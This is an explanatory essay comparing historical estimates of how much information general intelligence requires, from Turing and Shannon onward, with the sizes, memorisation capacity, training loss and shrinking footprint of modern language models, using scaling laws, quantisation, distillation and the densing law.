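# Estimates of how much information general intelligence requires, and how they fared

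## What an information estimate claims and how to score it

An information estimate of intelligence is a figure, usually in bits or bytes, for how much a machine would have to store or take in to do what a human mind does. Researchers have made such estimates since the early years of computing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ binary digits to play the "imitation game", in which it tries to pass for a person while answering typed questions. Later researchers based their estimates on the facts an adult knows, the connections between nerve cells, the letters of the genome, or everything that reaches the senses in a lifetime.

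For decades nobody could check these estimates, because no machine could do the tasks in question. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar services, can now do many of them, and each model has a definite size to compare with the old estimates. But the comparison is easy to get wrong, because estimates that seem to conflict often measure different things, and people use the word "required" in several senses without noticing.

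### Bits, tokens and parameters

The unit for these estimates, the bit, comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon. His *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) proposed measuring information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. A switch with two stable positions stores one bit, and N such switches have 2ᴺ joint positions and store N bits. On a teleprinter with 32 equally likely symbols, each symbol carries five bits, because 2⁵ is 32. Eight bits make a byte, which a computer normally uses to store one letter of plain English text.

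Real symbols are seldom equally likely, and a predictable message carries less information than a surprising one. Entropy is the average number of bits per symbol, given how probable each symbol is: H = −Σ p log₂ p. Suppose a source sends the letter A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. If the four letters were equally likely, each would need two bits. But a code that writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 uses one bit half the time, two bits a quarter of the time and three bits the rest of the time, which averages 1.75. The formula also gives 1.75, and no code can have a lower average. In English, E is common and Q is rare, so a text file likewise takes up more bits than the text carries in information.

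A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic steps, that predicts text. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that web. It processes text as tokens, which are pieces of text a little shorter on average than an English word. During pretraining, the network goes through an enormous amount of text and scores every possible next token, while the training program slightly adjusts the parameters so that the right token would have scored higher. Everything the model has learned by the end of pretraining is stored in its parameters.

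An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand.

### Four numbers for one system

Shannon distinguished how much a channel can carry from how much it does carry. A teleprinter line has a maximum rate, but whether its traffic reaches that rate depends on the sender. Likewise, the amount of information a mind has stored is a separate quantity from the amount its hardware could store. A learning system adds two more quantities, the information it has taken in and the information it started with. Turing made a similar division when he split the making of an adult mind into its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience.

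A hypothetical model shows how far apart the four can be. It has a billion parameters of 16 bits each and is pretrained on a trillion tokens, using a program 400,000 characters long. Calculating the remaining figures requires two conversion rates. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models on datasets of increasing size and found that memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The AI researcher Yann LeCun uses three bytes per token in an interview that IT之家 covered in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

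| Quantity | Count for the invented model | Bits | Nearest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it started with | 400,000 characters of program, 8 bits each | 3.2 million | The genome |
| What it has stored | 1 billion parameters, 3.6 bits each | 3.6 billion | What people demonstrably remember |
| What its hardware could store | 1 billion parameters, 16 bits each | 16 billion | Synapses, the connections between nerve cells |
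| What it has taken in | 1 trillion tokens, 3 bytes each | 24 trillion | A lifetime's sensory input |

The smallest and largest of these figures differ by almost seven orders of magnitude, and each is a correct answer to some question about how much information the model involves. So if one author puts the mind at a billion bits and another at a quadrillion, they do not necessarily disagree, because one may have counted memories and the other synapses.

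Every row is less certain than it looks. The figure for stored content depends heavily on method. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues, using random labels and its own family of small networks, and measured about 0.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, the invented model would store about 0.8 billion bits instead of 3.6 billion. The intake is measured as file size and would be smaller if measured as entropy. The starting program needs other software and a chip that somebody had to design, much as a genome needs a cell to read it.

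### What "required" means

Turing claimed that a billion bits are enough, so he would still be right if a machine with a tenth of that played the imitation game well.

A claim about the least possible amount of information is much bolder, because a single success with less refutes it. It is also hard to support, because experiments can find smaller amounts that are enough but cannot show that any even smaller amount would fail. When a small machine fails, the task may be impossible to fit in it, or people may just not have found the right program or training data yet.

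Then there is the amount that the first success happened to use, which is a fact about history. It reflects the budget and habits of whoever got there first, and first attempts are usually wasteful. The essayist Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, quotes a measurement from image recognition. A network called AlexNet set the standard in 2012. By 2019 a newer network could match it with about 44 times less calculation in training. Anyone who had read the requirement off AlexNet would have put it at least 1.6 orders of magnitude too high. (That measurement concerns calculation, and the size of a model need not shrink at the same pace.)

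A fair score therefore compares the estimate with two figures. The first-success size is the size of the first system known to reach a given ability, and the smallest known size is that of the smallest system so far shown to reach it. Each error is the base-ten logarithm of the estimate divided by the actual size. Suppose someone estimated 10¹² bits, the first success used 10¹¹, and a later system used only 10¹⁰. The estimate is one order of magnitude too high by the first comparison and two too high by the second. An estimate of 10¹⁰ bits would be one order too low by the first and exactly right by the second.

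Logarithms suit the subject because the estimates differ so widely. The estimates of the brain's storage that Turing had seen spanned five orders of magnitude, so a factor of two matters little. The first-success size changes only if historians find an earlier success, while the smallest known size can only fall. As it falls, an estimate that looks too high today will look worse, and one that looks too low may look right in five years.

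The comparison also has to match quantities of the same kind: remembered facts with what a model has stored, synapses with the space its parameters take up, a lifetime's input with training text, and the genome with the starting program. Even then, the choice of conversion rate matters. Counting a parameter as 16 bits of storage rather than 3.6 bits of learned content changes the result by about two-thirds of an order of magnitude, and using the lower measurement of 0.8 bits increases the difference to 1.3 orders of magnitude. Two estimates that score within one order of magnitude of each other are therefore too close to rank.

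### Why a good requirement can give a bad date

Many people who estimated a requirement wanted to know when machines would meet it, which also takes an estimate of how fast the field is approaching it. Forecasters now usually measure this speed in effective compute, the amount of calculation used in training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from rising investment and 3 from better algorithms, and round the product down to tenfold growth a year.

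The waiting time is the number of orders of magnitude still to cover, divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth. Alexander reviews a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used biological quantities to guess how much calculation a human-level machine would need. He judges that those guesses have held up well. But her model had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, and the growth was later measured at 10.7-fold. The difference came mostly from algorithms improving much faster than she had assumed. Over the twelve orders of magnitude Alexander mentions, the slower rate gives a wait of nearly 22 years and the faster one less than 12. An error of one order of magnitude in the requirement would have moved the date by one or two years.

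*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes this division of blame and treats the requirement as the hard part of the problem. That worry is reasonable when the candidate estimates are far apart, as Cotra's were. One of them, the total computation done by all animal brains in evolutionary history, came to 10⁴⁵ operations, while the largest model of 2020 had used about 10²³. An error of ten orders of magnitude shifts the forecast by a decade or more at either rate.

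Another weakness of estimates in bits as forecasts is that they give the size of the store but not how long it will take someone to work out what to put in it. Turing thought the problem was "mainly one of programming", and a count of synapses cannot predict a programmer's progress. An author can be right about the size and wrong by decades about the date, so the two need separate scores.

### No agreed finishing line

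An estimate of what general intelligence requires would ideally be scored against the first machine to have it, but there is no agreed test for identifying that machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades earlier that found more than seventy definitions of intelligence. It also cites the 2023 dispute over whether an early frontier model showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, in which the two sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that some commentators deny AGI is possible at all, while others, including Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, speculate that commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI.

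Defining general intelligence as "human level" also leaves the threshold unclear. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ in upbringing, schooling and access to tools, and that there is no standard list of tasks for comparing a machine with them. Genewein and colleagues use the term for roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks, and treat intelligence as a continuum on which the exact threshold matters little. That is sensible for thinking about what happens after AI reaches human level, but it doesn't help identify the first system to do so.

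Two careful attempts to define general intelligence lead to different verdicts on recent models. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide that into ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-4, released in 2023, scores 27 out of 100 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57, so neither comes close to qualifying. Both score zero for storing new long-term memories. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer yes. Part of their evidence is that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5, a model released between those two, for the human 73% of the time. By their standard, the old estimates can now be checked against a first success.

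To avoid this problem, estimates can be scored against three named abilities instead of a single line. The first is holding a conversation as a human would, which is the ability Turing attached his number to. The second is answering commonsense questions, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-4 full marks on this part of their scale. The third and most demanding is finishing professional tasks that take a skilled person a day. In February 2026 Alexander described models as just about to reach that level, and the strongest ones have since passed it on software tasks. Each ability has its own first-success size, so an estimate can be accurate for one and inaccurate for another.

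Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, would object that conversation and commonsense tests capture only aspects of intelligence. They are right, but the scoring doesn't assume that these tests capture all of it. They go further and argue that human intelligence is itself specialised, tuned by evolution to a narrow range of tasks. They also review seven well-known definitions of AGI and reject each as infeasible, inconsistent or impossible to assess.

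LeCun, one of their co-authors, goes further and denies that language models are on the path to human-level intelligence. He ran Meta's AI laboratory for twelve years and left to build systems that learn from video how the physical world behaves. As The Next Web reported in *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026), he grants that language models pass exams and write well, but points out that nobody has a domestic robot and that no machine can do what a house cat does. His objection doesn't affect scores for conversation and written questions, since he does not dispute that the models produce the answers, but it does rule out inferring general intelligence from those scores. If LeCun is right, no system has yet achieved general intelligence, so there is no known size to compare estimates with, and an estimate that looks far too high beside today's models could turn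 out to be close.

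## What the first capable language models needed

Checking an old estimate requires a capable model whose size is known. OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 in 2020, but it has not published the size of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch in 2022, or of any flagship model since. Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their flagship models either. The firm numbers therefore come from GPT-3 and from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

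### Published sizes

| Model | Year | Parameters | Bits, at 16 per parameter | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 6.5 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 10.7 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 16.6 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 15 |

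The parameter and token counts come from the makers' technical reports on their models. GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs but easily lost track of a conversation, so the table includes it only for historical context. Models have kept growing since Kimi K2. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, or 25.6 trillion bits at 16 bits each. It is the largest of the open-weight models that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) used to calibrate a test of factual knowledge. The whole range from GPT-3 to DeepSeek V4 Pro is a factor of nine, just under one order of magnitude.

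Counting 16 bits per parameter gives a common basis for comparing models, but the downloads can be smaller. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 come with most of their parameters at 8 bits, which roughly halves the file.

Models also differ in how many of their parameters they use at a time. GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 use every parameter to process every token. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are "mixtures of experts", which contain many sub-networks and a small selector that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, and Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion. The smaller count matters for the computation needed to run a model, but the total is the better measure of how much information it can store. Across 41 open-weight mixtures of experts, Li found that total size accounted for 67% of the variation in scores on factual questions, and the active part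 for only 41%. A controlled experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, supports this. Their networks with 32 experts used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, yet stored only about 1.3 times less information per parameter than ordinary networks.

### Estimates for the closed models

Outsiders usually infer a closed model's size from its speed and price, which leaves an uncertainty of a factor of two or more. Li, who works at Pine AI, instead estimates size from a model's answers to 1,400 factual questions. The questions fall into seven tiers of obscurity, from facts that almost any model can reproduce to the research fields of rarely cited computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Li uses this relationship to estimate a closed model's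 size from its score.

By this method, GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters and Claude Fable 5 about 3.5 trillion. These estimates are very rough. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and above a trillion parameters the line is based on only two open models. The method also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated at 236 billion parameters, about a quarter of the figure for the older Opus 4.5, and Li attributes the drop to refusals.

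GPT-4 matters most here because it was an early model to get full marks for commonsense on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. It scored 68.6% on Li's questions, almost the same as GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.1, the line gives 634 billion parameters, with an interval of 198 billion to 2 trillion. Allen-Zhu and Li mention an old rumour that GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters, which is within that interval. With either figure, GPT-4 would take up about 10¹³ bits at 16 bits per parameter, which puts it among the models in the table.

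### How many bits of fact a parameter holds

To measure how many bits of fact a parameter can hold, Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of invented people. They drew each person's name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random from lists of known length, so they could calculate exactly how much information a biography contained. A birth date with 67,200 possibilities carries about 16 bits, one university out of 300 about 8 bits, and gender one bit. Apart from the name, the attributes total 47.6 bits per person. A name adds about 4 bits when 10 million people share a pool of 160 million possible names, so 10 million biographies contain about 516 million bits.

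The researchers turned these facts into English sentences with varied wording and order, and trained networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters on them. They calculated the minimum number of bits each network must have stored from how well it predicted the names and attributes. When the training text stated each fact 1,000 times, the best networks reached 2 bits per parameter and none exceeded 2.3, whatever their depth or width. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the facts about all 10 million people would take about 260 million parameters. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

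After some further training, the networks could answer direct questions, such as when a given person was born, so they had not merely memorized the sentences. Rounding the parameters from 16 bits to 8 did almost no harm, so half of the file was unnecessary for storing these facts, but rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

When seven out of every eight training tokens were junk, the networks stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk, even though they saw each useful fact 100 times. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, raised this to half. The figure of 2 bits per parameter was measured on invented biographies, which are cleaner than real training text, so a model trained on the open web may hold less.

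Morris and colleagues got their higher figure of 3.6 bits from strings of random tokens. Random strings have no patterns, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. A network can also predict ordinary text well by knowing English, which they call generalisation and count separately. If the dataset keeps growing after a network has reached its capacity, the network stores less about the particular texts and begins to generalise.

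Morris and colleagues counted every bit of a string that a network had absorbed, in whatever form. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and attributes, although the network also had to use parameters for the English sentences containing them. So 2 bits per parameter is the better rate for comparing a model with an estimate of human factual knowledge, and 3.6 bits is better for comparing it with an estimate of raw memory.

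A more recent experiment challenges the idea of a fixed rate. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, that could memorise a given set of random facts perfectly. They tried datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, tuned the training settings for each, and showed each fact up to 40,000 times. The width the network needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. If this held at large scale, a slightly wider network could memorise far more facts. They argue that earlier experiments found worse results because training was stopped too early. One of those experiments, by Lu and colleagues, had concluded that memorising Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters.

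But their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every name in the data, and in these experiments the table grew with the number of facts. Random, independent facts cannot be compressed, so the bits needed to store them grow at least in proportion to their number. Once there are enough facts, layers that grow only with the square of a logarithm cannot hold them all, and the table has to store the rest. The experiments show that the layers can be surprisingly small, but not that a whole network can store many more bits per parameter than Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

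The estimate of 2 bits per parameter could also be too low by at most a factor of four, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks kept their capacity at 8 bits of precision, and an 8-bit parameter can't store more than 8 bits. The rate has not visibly improved in practice. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no significant rise in factual knowledge at a given size, although small models became much better at reasoning over the same period.

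### One model worked through

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 6.5 trillion bits of disk space, which is the figure comparable to an estimate of the brain's storage space. The model could store about 0.8 trillion bits of facts at 2 bits per parameter, or memorise about 1.5 trillion bits of random text at 3.6 bits per parameter. Its disk space is eight times its capacity for facts, so using the wrong figure to score an estimate would distort the score by 0.9 orders of magnitude.

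That 0.8 trillion bits is Llama's capacity, and nobody has measured how much of it the model uses. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain 20.5 billion words and fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. Llama's capacity is nearly 60 times that. But the web states many facts only a few times, and if Llama stored everything at the rate for facts seen 100 times, it would hold about 0.4 trillion bits.

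The training text was much larger than the model. At three bytes per token, its 15.6 trillion tokens come to about 374 trillion bits, far more language than any child hears. Much of that text is redundant, and training loss can be used to estimate how much.

### Training loss as bits per token

Training loss measures how well a model predicts the next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over all the steps. It is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

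Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 1/8, "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/4. With base-two logarithms, the three tokens contribute 3, 1 and 2 bits, an average of 2 bits per token. Researchers normally use natural logarithms, which give the same average as 1.39 nats. Dividing nats by 0.693 gives bits. Perplexity converts the average into a number of equally likely options, so 2 bits per token is a perplexity of 4.

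These are bits in Shannon's sense. A program can use the model's probabilities to encode the text, giving likelier tokens shorter codes, and the encoded file will take up almost exactly the number of bits in the loss. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor. In the post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes training a model as training a compressor on a very large body of data, and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence.

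Shannon had a person guess the letters of an unfamiliar text one at a time and used the guesses to estimate its entropy, as *Know Your Limits* (2025) recounts. His 1951 result was roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, reached 0.67 bits per byte on a large sample of web text. This is near the bottom of Shannon's range, though the texts and alphabets differ. At that rate, the information in the text is about a twelfth of its file size.

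Loss is also somewhat related to ability. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared language models on text compression and on standard tests, and found that average scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell. But loss is a poor measure of how much a model knows. Allen-Zhu and Li warn that averaging loss over all tokens mixes facts with filler, and that a model can lower this average by getting much better at easy text while getting slightly worse at hard text.

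### How makers chose size and data

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a laboratory with a fixed computing budget can train a large network on a little text or a smaller one on more. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls along smooth power laws as size, data and computation increase. Making a network ten times larger, with ample data, cut its loss by about 16%. They concluded that extra computation should go mostly into size. With ten times the computation, they recommended a network about five times larger, trained on about twice as much text. GPT-3, which OpenAI described a few months later, had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, which fits that advice.

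The advice was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 networks and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter. They traced part of the disagreement to a training setting that Kaplan's team had not matched to the length of each run. To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, an earlier model four times its size that was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens with about the same amount of computation.

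Their fitted formula, for N parameters and D tokens, splits the loss in nats into three parts:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large network with infinite text. The other two terms are the loss added by limited network size and limited text. For GPT-3 they are about 0.06 and 0.25, so by this formula the shortage of text added about four times as much loss as the limited size. With the same training compute and 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3 would have had about 51 billion parameters instead of 175 billion. A requirement estimated from GPT-3's size is therefore about half an order of magnitude too high, even before considering any other improvement.

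The 1.69 may be only the floor for networks of this kind rather than the true entropy of the text, and it depends on the fit. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same data in 2024 and got 1.82. Either value converts to about 2.5 bits per token. If that holds approximately for Llama's text too, its 15.6 trillion tokens carried about 39 trillion bits, roughly a tenth of their file size. An estimate of lifetime input can therefore change by a factor of ten depending on whether it counts raw or compressed data.

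Later models go well beyond 20 tokens per parameter, mainly because the Chinchilla rule minimises the computation needed for training and leaves out the computation needed for use. Each answer takes computation in proportion to the parameters in use, so a company with many millions of users saves money by training a smaller network for longer than the rule suggests. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. The best ratio also varies with the data and the training method. For its largest model, Meta ran scaling experiments that gave an optimum of about 402 billion parameters and 16.5 trillion tokens, or 41 per parameter. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were trained on about 400 and 480 tokens per active parameter. Their ratios in the table are closer to the Chinchilla rule only because they count all parameters, most of which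 are inactive at any moment.

### Loss since GPT-3.5

In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 to argue that laboratories should agree on common limits based on loss. OpenAI measured these losses on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values, and *OpenAI 公开大模型 "困惑度" 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) gives the abilities that Pachocki associates with each.

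| Loss in nats per token | Bits per token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 1.43 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 1.31 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | below 1.15 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 1.10 | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |

A chatbot and a solver of open problems differ in loss by only a third of a bit per token. These values are far below Chinchilla's because code is more predictable than ordinary prose. The size of the improvement depends on the floor, the code's true entropy, which nobody knows. The models would have removed almost 60% of the avoidable loss since GPT-3.5 if the floor were 0.6 nats per token, but 23% if it were zero. 杨 reports that Pachocki acknowledges this uncertainty and thinks tiny reductions near the floor could bring very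 large gains in intelligence. He expects further new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 nats.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the evaluation group METR, Denain and Ajeya Cotra, who made the 2020 forecast, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 published models (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under a power law, each further reduction takes more compute than the one before, so a sudden acceleration needs an explanation.

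In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw gives a mundane explanation for the bend in the curve, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up by applying two years of research at once to a large stock of unused computing power. The bend would then reflect events at one company. This explanation fits the long flat stretch before 2026, though gw offers it only as a baseline that other explanations must improve on.

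The measurement may also be at fault. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI had little unseen code to test on, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact. It also notes that the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokeniser with a larger vocabulary makes longer tokens, which carry more bits each, so without a correction the newer models would look worse than they are. Another worry is that recent models train on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested something close to this on open-weight models, and his results barely changed when he measured loss on web pages instead of code.

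A model's size and loss don't capture what it learns after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as solving scientific problems and writing code. That stage can matter a lot. In OpenAI's data, as Don't Worry About the Vase points out, GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, but the newer model could do far more.

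Ivanov estimated the size of the effect using 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. He compared their loss before reinforcement learning with their final scores on an index that combines many tests. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved. He is unsure whether the same holds for closed models. If it does, much of the difference between a capable model and a weak one comes from how later training uses what the model has already learned, and a network of a size that failed in 2023 could succeed today without predicting its training text any better.

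## How small a capable model can be made

The makers of GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B wanted good models and had little reason to look for the smallest ones that would do. Companies that put language models on phones do, because an app can often use only 200 to 300 megabytes of memory. Their work gives the best evidence of how small capable models have been made. They save space by using fewer bits per parameter and fewer parameters.

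### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantisation means storing each parameter less precisely. For example, a group of 64 parameters might have values between −0.7 and 0.8. Four bits can distinguish 16 levels, so the program spaces 16 levels 0.1 apart across that range and rounds each parameter to the nearest one. A parameter of 0.2374 becomes 0.2, which is level 9 counting from zero. The file then needs four bits per parameter instead of 16, plus the spacing and lowest value for the group.

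Rounding a network's parameters makes its predictions worse. The usual remedy is to continue training with the rounding switched on, so that the parameters settle on values that still work when rounded. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (Alibaba's MNN Team, 2026) describes doing this to a model with 300 million parameters. The team kept an unrounded copy and trained the rounded one to match its predictions. The average score over eleven tests fell only from 50.0 to 49.6, and the rounded model takes up 173 megabytes, or 1.4 billion bits.

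PrismML, a company that grew out of research at Caltech, rounds much more coarsely. *Introducing Ternary Bonsai* describes models in which each parameter can only be −s, 0 or +s. A choice among three values takes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The number s takes 16 bits, but 128 parameters share it, so it adds only 0.125 bits to each, for a total of about 1.7 bits per parameter. At that rate, the largest model in the company's newer Bonsai 2 family, with 27 billion parameters, fits in 5.95 gigabytes instead of 54. PrismML reports that this model keeps 98.2% of the unrounded model's average test score.

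### Fewer parameters

In ordinary pretraining, a network learns only which token came next in the text, such as "chocolate" after "I really like". In distillation, a small "student" network learns from the output of another network, the "teacher", which is usually larger. The teacher might give "chocolate" a probability of 1/4, "coffee" 1/5 and "music" 1/10, so the student learns from one example which other continuations are plausible. A cruder method is to train the student on text the teacher wrote, which works even when the teacher's probabilities are secret.

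The MNN Team used four teachers, specialising in code, mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. The student writes an answer, the relevant teacher gives its own probabilities for each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This corrects mistakes the student actually makes, which a fixed set of model answers might not contain. The team's formula favours matching the teacher's most likely choices over covering every possible one, because a small network lacks the capacity to match them all.

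### Two tests, followed over time

Two tests have been around long enough to show how small a model can be and still reach a fixed score. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and guessing earns 25%. GSM8K has multi-step school mathematics problems.

| Score reached | Model | Year | Parameters | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, about 44% | GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 2.8 trillion |
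| | MNN-Pocket | 2026 | 0.3 billion | 1.4 billion |
| MMLU, over 60% | LLaMA-65B | 2023 | 65 billion | 1.0 trillion |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2024 | 1.5 billion | 25 billion |
| | Ternary Bonsai 4B | 2026 | 4 billion | 6.9 billion |
| GSM8K, over 50% | LLaMA-65B | 2023 | 65 billion | 1.0 trillion |
| | MNN-Pocket | 2026 | 0.3 billion | 1.4 billion |

GPT-3 is the only closed model in the table. Its score comes from the researchers who created MMLU, and the other scores come from the models' makers. The comparison is approximate, because the makers of the 2026 models used a corrected version of MMLU, and the MNN Team let its model write out its reasoning before answering. Nobody keeps an official record of the smallest model at each score, so smaller models with the same scores may exist.

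Matching GPT-3's score now takes about a two-thousandth as many bits, a drop of 3.3 orders of magnitude. About 2.8 of those come from using fewer parameters and the other 0.5 from rounding them. But 44% is weak on a test where guessing earns 25%. Among the models in the table, scoring above 60% takes about five times as many bits.

Passing school-level tests is also much easier than finishing a professional task that takes a skilled person a day. The first models that can do such a task are recent, so developers have had little time to shrink them.

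How fast models seem to shrink can depend greatly on which model the comparison starts from. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025 State of AI in 10 Charts* (2025) gives a 142-fold reduction in the parameters needed to pass 60% on MMLU, from 540 billion for PaLM in 2022 to 3.8 billion for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini in 2024. But Chinchilla scored over 67% in 2022 with 70 billion parameters, and starting from it makes the reduction only 18-fold.

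### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure the trend across many models. They define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. MiniCPM-3-4B, for example, has a density of about 3, so a reference model would need roughly 12 billion parameters to match its 4 billion.

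To find effective sizes, the researchers trained six small networks, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a formula for how loss on the correct answers falls with size and training data. They then used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve relating that loss to test scores. Together, the two formulas predict the score of a reference model of any size. The researchers worked backwards through them to convert a score into an effective size, assuming a trillion training tokens.

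Across 29 open models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the highest density so far followed this line, with t in days:

ln(density) = 0.0073 t + constant

Density therefore doubles about every 95 days (ln 2 / 0.0073). A later journal version covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the model size needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 11 each year.

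The table supports this pace only from LLaMA-65B to Qwen2.5-1.5B, when the size needed to pass 60% on MMLU fell 42-fold in 19 months, halving every three and a half months. The size needed to solve half of the GSM8K problems halved about every six months over the 45 months from LLaMA-65B to MNN-Pocket. If the law had held throughout, a network of about 9 million parameters could now do this, but MNN-Pocket is over 30 times that size.

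Test questions and close copies of them get into training data, and a model that has seen them looks denser than it is. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this and left out models with separate instruction training partly because of it, but many developers now mix similar material into pretraining. Some of the team also work for ModelBest, which helped develop the MiniCPM models, and these are among the densest on the chart.

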